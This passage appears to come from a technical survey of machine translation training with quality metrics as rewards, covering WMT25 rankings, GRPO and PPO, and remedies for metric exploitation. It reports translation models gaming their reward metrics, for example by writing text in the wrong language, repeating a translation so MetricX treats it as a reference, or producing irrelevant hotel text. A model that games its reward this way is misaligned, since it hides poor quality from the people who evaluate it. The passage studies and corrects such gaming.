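Gains in untuned languages don't rule out interference either, because a style that CometKiwi overrates could carry over from German to Lithuanian just as real improvements could. The strongest evidence against interference is the human evaluation, which covers two languages and one fairly small model. For the other 28 languages, the evidence still comes from automatic metrics.

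### The WMT25 rankings

The WMT 2025 competition allows a wider comparison of metric scores with human judgment. The organisers ranked all systems automatically, then had people rate about 18 per language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports both rankings. The automatic ranking, AutoRank, averages scores from CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX and two language models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The best system scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

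AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human ratings. Human raters put it in the top group for Italian and Korean and second for Czech and Russian, but only fifth for Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, in the top group for 14 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic scores were too high because its training used XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge as rewards.

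Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned about such inflation in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, before the human results came in. Their scores for each metric show where it occurred, and the table combines these scores with the later human scores for English–Czech. Shy-hunyuan-MT, CommandA-WMT and Laniqo all used preference tuning, and the last two also used MBR decoding.

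| | XCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX error | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | 6.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | 5.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 0.628 | 6.5 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| CommandA-WMT | 0.594 | 0.645 | 6.0 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 0.630 | 6.6 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Command A | 0.524 | 0.609 | 7.6 | 82.5 | 76.4 |
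| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 6.5 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

The clearest case is Laniqo, which XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL scored above Gemini, while human raters scored it more than 20 points below Gemini. Adding MetricX as a third trained metric would not have exposed the problem, because it scored Laniqo level with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.1 ranked these systems in the same order as the human raters, except that it ranked its own translations second.

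Small differences in the human column need caution because the published statistics list only one annotator for English–Czech. Human scores can be unreliable for other language pairs too. When a researcher re-rated 40 Serbian documents, Claude 4's average fell from 85.9 in the official evaluation to 63.2, while Shy-hunyuan-MT's hardly changed, from 86.4 to 85.8.

### Two versions of Command A

Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, competed alongside CommandA-WMT, the same model with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. People rated translations from both versions for eight language pairs, including the six below.

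| | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

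The adapted version ranked higher in all eight pairs under AutoRank and in six under human evaluation. The adaptation therefore improved translation in most pairs, but by less than the AutoRank scores indicate. For Italian, CommandA-WMT was well ahead of Gemini in the automatic ranking (2.6 against 4.4, where lower is better) but almost four points behind it in the human scores. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of MBR decoding, and Pombal and colleagues expect the interference from MBR decoding to be stronger.

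The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has a more specific cause. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. QE metrics are likely to miss this error because their input doesn't specify the target variety. XCOMET-XL, MetricX and CometKiwi-XL all scored CommandA-WMT above Command A, but GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, scored CommandA-WMT lower, at 75.4 against 80.0 for Command A. If a metric can't recognise the wrong dialect, selecting translations with it can make the error more common, and evaluating with a similar metric won't reveal the increase.

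A system developed with metrics doesn't always rank lower with human raters than in AutoRank. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model that used preference tuning, MBR decoding and QE-based selection, ranked fourth in AutoRank for English–Chinese but first with human raters. Claude 4 also did better with human raters for English–Russian, where it tied for third despite an AutoRank score of 8.7.

### Human ratings from WMT26

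*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced up to 20 language pairs for the 2026 competition, which again used human evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the released data cover 48 systems, with about 102,000 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors. One entry was a set of machine-made reference translations, which people rated like any other system.

Researchers can use these ratings to repeat the 2025 comparison with newer systems. Developers have begun to lose confidence in the older metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, describes an internal evaluation in which XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlated well with human judgment, and strong general-purpose language models correlated better.

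## The same metrics as rewards in online reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a quality metric as the reward in online reinforcement learning (RL). The model translates some sentences, the metric scores the translations, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model before it translates the next sentences.

### Four translations of one sentence

Suppose a model generates four translations of a sentence and a metric scores them 0.84, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.90. A developer building a best-worst pair keeps the last two translations and discards the gap between their scores.

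Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used online method, learns from all four. It turns each score R_i into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.036.

| Translation | Metric score | Role in a preference pair | GRPO advantage |
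|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | none | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.86 | none | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | rejected | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0.90 | chosen | 1.39 |

The advantages preserve the relative spacing of the scores but not the size of the gaps. Scores of 0.849, 0.851, 0.845 and 0.855 would give the same four advantages, so a metric's noise on nearly equal translations can change the model as much as a real difference in quality. With only two translations, the advantages are always −1 and 1, and GRPO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's.

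GRPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where G is the number of translations and π_old is the model that generated them. At ε = 0.2, a common setting, translation 4 stops contributing once it is 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, and translation 3 stops once it is 20% less probable. The updated model then generates new translations and the process repeats. Apart from the clipping and the rescaled rewards, this is the same objective from which DPO derives its loss.

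Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is older than GRPO and uses the same clipping. According to *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two differ in how they calculate the advantage. PPO uses a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward, and subtracts this estimate from the actual reward. If the critic predicts 0.85 for this sentence, translation 4 has an advantage of about 0.05. GRPO needs no critic, but it has to generate several translations of every sentence, and a group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal.

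### Who writes the translations, and at what cost

A developer can also run DPO in rounds, each time generating new translations with the updated model and ranking them. This approach falls between training on fixed pairs and fully online training.

| | DPO or CPO on fixed pairs | Repeated rounds of DPO | GRPO or PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the translations | any model or person | the model as it was at the start of the round | the current model |
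| When the metric scores them | once, before training | once per round | throughout training |
| What holds the model near its start | the reference model (DPO) or the SFT term (CPO) | the reference model | clipping, often with a KL penalty |

Clipping only weakly restrains the model over a long run because it limits only the change since the latest samples. Ten updates that each raise a translation's probability by 20% make it about six times as probable. The KL penalty measures the distance from the original model, but some developers drop it. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, set its weight to zero because the penalty kept the model from varying the length of its answers. They found that translation quality improved with or without the penalty.

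Online training doesn't always need more scores than preference tuning on pairs. Feng and colleagues sampled eight translations for each of 13,130 sentences, about 105,000 in total, and training a model took about 13 hours on four GPUs. CRPO started from about 1.5 million scored samples, but Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, generated only two translations per input and ranked them with COMET. In their sentence-level baseline, CPO on such pairs raised the COMET score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 87.03 to 87.51.

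The larger difference in cost is that a developer can reuse a fixed dataset, while every new online run needs new translations and new scores. This becomes expensive when the judge is a large language model. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, estimate that one training run of DeepTrans, an earlier literary translation model, would cost $318 in fees for its judge, DeepSeek-V3. Generating their own preference data was a one-time cost of $168.

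### Searching for a metric's errors

A fixed dataset can reward only errors that its candidates already contain. Suppose a model translates into the wrong language once in 1,000 times, and the metric wrongly ranks those translations above correct ones. With four candidates for each of 2,000 sentences, the dataset contains about eight such translations, however long training lasts.

In online training, rewarding translations in the wrong language makes the model produce more of them, and these are rewarded in turn. If the odds of this error start at about 1 to 1,000 and double every 20 updates, about half of all translations are in the wrong language after 200 updates. The model can also combine errors or develop new ones that none of the original candidates contained.

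Fixed pairs have a different weakness, because no metric scores the model's own outputs during training. BLOOMZ began to repeat itself under DPO with a small β, and DPO and SimPO destroyed X-ALMA's ability to translate. In online training, the metric would have scored these outputs as they appeared, and training would have discouraged them if it gave them low scores, as COMET did for X-ALMA's.

With repeated rounds of preference tuning, an error can compound only when a new round starts. Professional translators confirmed the improvements from Direct Quality Optimization's five rounds, but this doesn't show how many rounds would be safe.

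### Early cases

The most extreme early failure came in 2023, when Yan and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEURT scores and it produced text praising a hotel. Their method, minimum risk training, weights each candidate translation's score by the probability the model assigns to that candidate. BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the letter "a".

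The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model already had a tendency that BLEURT could reinforce. With BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, a German–English model learned to repeat "Mallorca!" many times. COMET was a much more robust reward. Training on it for English–German raised COMET by 13%, lowered BLEU by 15%, and raised BLEURT slightly.

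He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found similar problems with QE metrics. In each round, the current model generated eight translations for each of 1,024 sentences, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring translation of each. LLaMA-2-7B went through 10 rounds and NLLB-1.3B through 20.

The metric gave two bad translations of a Chinese sentence about how to drink Red Label whisky higher scores than a correct one. The correct English translation scored 2.84. A version that continued with five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58 although the target language was English. Such errors were rare at first but spread quickly in later rounds.

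The next table shows averages for NLLB on four directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward.

| | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Reward alone | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| Reward with penalty | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET-22 rose while BLEURT fell by 18 points. The team inspected the output and found many translations in the wrong language, which confirmed that quality had dropped. COMET-22 uses a reference translation and wasn't the reward, but it belongs to the same family as the reward metric. The penalty excluded any candidate in the wrong language or of implausible length. LLaMA-2 did not need the penalty on these languages, as its BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 with the reward alone, so the damage depends on the model as well as the metric.

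### Newer metrics, similar failures

Better metrics have not removed the problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B, a model for about 100 languages, with GRPO on untranslated text. Their first reward was the QE mode of MetricX-24, one of the strongest metrics at WMT 2024. They then added a language-identification program, which gave any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible reward, and after that a word aligner, which compared source and translation for missing or added content.

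The table gives results on FLORES. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words, and the XCOMET score counts any output in the wrong language as a complete failure.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
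| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With MetricX alone as the reward, the model almost stopped writing in the requested language, despite a small KL penalty. The language check fixed that, but the model tended to add content, and its spBLEU stayed below the starting value. This version had the highest XCOMET score. Word alignment brought the output length close to the reference translations' 62 tokens and raised spBLEU.

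Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, exploited a weakness in MetricX by writing its translation twice, and eventually all of its outputs took this form. MetricX can work with or without a reference translation, and it processes all its input texts as one string. Liu and colleagues believe that it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Ordinary candidate pools would hardly ever contain such repeated translations, so training on fixed pairs would be unlikely to teach this behavior.

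People compared the original LLaMAX3 with the version trained using both checks. From English to Kannada, they preferred the new translation in 51% of cases and rated the two equal in 39%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. MetricX was evidently a useful reward once simple programs compensated for its worst weaknesses.

A language model that writes out its judgment can also fail when it replaces the metric as the reward. *GRRM* (2026) reports that one such model broke down during GRPO, mostly in translation out of English, whether or not the translation model reasoned before answering. The paper's own reward model, which judges a group of translations relative to each other, held up better.

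### Adding BLEU to the reward

Another remedy is to combine a neural metric with a lexical one, as Feng and colleagues did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU, CometKiwi, or the sum of the two as the reward. These are the results for English–Chinese on the WMT 2024 test data.

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
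| CometKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Using CometKiwi alone as the reward raised the neural scores most but cut BLEU by a quarter, much as CPO on the ALMA-R pairs did for translation out of English. The combined reward kept about two thirds of the gain on both neural metrics and produced the highest BLEU score. *Translation with Thought* (2026) also found that BLEU fell quickly when COMET or CometKiwi was the only quality reward, and attributed the drop to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. To counter this, the paper likewise adds BLEU to the reward.

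A fall in BLEU does not prove exploitation, however. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT as the reward for translation into English. BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for translation from Japanese, but across the study's four language pairs, crowdworkers tended to prefer the BLEURT-trained model's translations for keeping the meaning and leaving less out. Only the advantage in completeness held for every pair, and each comparison covered just 50 tasks.

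Including BLEU in the reward also requires reference translations, which QE metrics were supposed to make unnecessary, and means that BLEU can no longer serve as an independent check on the trained model.

Combining rewards can go wrong if one varies much more than the other. In Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues' *MO-GRPO* (2025), a small Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese using the sum of two rewards, BLEURT and a score for how easy Japanese text is to read. The readability score varied more, so it dominated the advantages. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead of Japanese.

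If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage calculated from their sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Ichihara and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add them, which makes both correlations 0.71. When GPT-4o-mini judged accuracy and readability together, it preferred the resulting translations 68.8% of the time over those of the original model, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO. The method only balances the rewards, so it can't correct an error that all of them share.

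### Online and offline training compared

A fair comparison would start from one model, use the same metric for both kinds of training, and give each a similar number of scored translations. Lin and colleagues come fairly close in their experiment on English–Chinese literary translation. They started all the preference methods from the same SFT version of Qwen3-8B. They built about 180,000 pairs from translations that a larger Qwen model had written, revised and scored.

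DPO, CPO and SimPO used these pairs directly. For GRPO, the team first trained a reward model on the pairs. This model ranked 72.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and the team added a small BLEU term to its score. The table shows ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training after SFT | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 65.74 |
| SimPO | 62.62 |
| DPO | 63.39 |
| CPO | 63.67 |
| GRPO with the reward model only | 64.48 |
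| GRPO with BLEU only | 65.49 |
| GRPO with both | 67.25 |

Lin and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to its stable two-stage training and its exploration of new translations. But GRPO improved on SFT only when its reward included BLEU. With the reward model alone, GRPO was about one point better than DPO and CPO, and all three made the model worse.

The pairs may also have disadvantaged the offline methods. More than half of the held-out pairs differed by less than 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the training pairs were presumably similar. DPO on such neighbouring pairs had already lowered BLOOMZ's scores. The learning rate for DPO, CPO and SimPO was also 100 times GRPO's. GRPO worked better in this setup, but the result does not show that online training is better in general. Language models did all the judging, although four of them largely agreed on how to rank the translation systems.

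Several other studies compare online training with SFT. Liu and colleagues used their full reward, including both checks, to choose the best of 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuned LLaMAX3 on the winners. They compared the result with GRPO training on the same reward, averaging results over all 1,414 translation directions.

| | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
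| Before training | 17.27 | 64.97 | 7.42 |
| SFT on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | 6.70 |
| GRPO | 19.49 | 71.34 | 5.40 |

SFT achieved 70% of GRPO's gain on spBLEU but only 36% of its gain on each neural metric. GRPO may have improved the translations more in ways that spBLEU doesn't measure, or it may have fitted the model more closely to MetricX, which was part of the reward, and to errors that MetricX shares with XCOMET.

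*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) does the same for rewards based on agreement among a model's own translations, the principle behind MBR decoding. GRPO reached an average COMET score of 0.719, against 0.672 for SFT on translations chosen by MBR decoding and 0.711 for MBR decoding itself. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 0.748. Without that division, tiny score differences no longer count as much as large ones, but the variant also treats long outputs differently.

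Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human translations. For English–Chinese, the XCOMET score was 74.29 after SFT, 76.03 after RL, and 76.36 after RL with a reasoning step before each translation, so the reasoning step explains little of the gain. RL's measured lead over SFT may be somewhat inflated, because the reward included CometKiwi, which is closely related to XCOMET.

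Online training thus did better than SFT in all three studies, at least on automatic metrics. CPO also did better than SFT on ALMA for translation out of English, so these results do not show whether GRPO would beat training on well-chosen preference pairs.

### Translation models trained online

Several recent translation models use online training, usually after SFT and with more than one reward. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO with XCOMET-XXL, a score from DeepSeek-V3, and a terminology reward. XCOMET can miss wrong terms, so the terminology reward uses word alignment to check how many key terms from the reference translation also occur in the model's output. For the next version, the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately and combines the scores into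 one reward.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) combines MetricX in QE mode with models that mark individual errors and unnatural passages. Training can then penalize the words at fault in addition to using the score for the whole translation, whereas a standard preference pair doesn't identify those words.

*Omnilingual MT* first tried GRPO with lexical rewards. When the instructions all followed a narrow template, the model improved only on similar inputs, and more varied instructions solved this. Starting from an SFT model was also a problem, because such a model tends to produce nearly the same translation every time, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. *Omnilingual MT* then switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward that weighted chrF++ and MetricX equally, and added a KL penalty to keep the model close to its SFT version.

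Seed-X, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, has one version trained on instructions and another trained further with PPO. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), the PPO version scores 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than the instruction-trained one on two automatic measures for translation from English into Arabic and Czech.

Developers can use both kinds of training. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used preference optimisation after SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards, which are given for results that a program can check. They wanted models that translate well and also follow general instructions, and a translation metric measures only translation quality.
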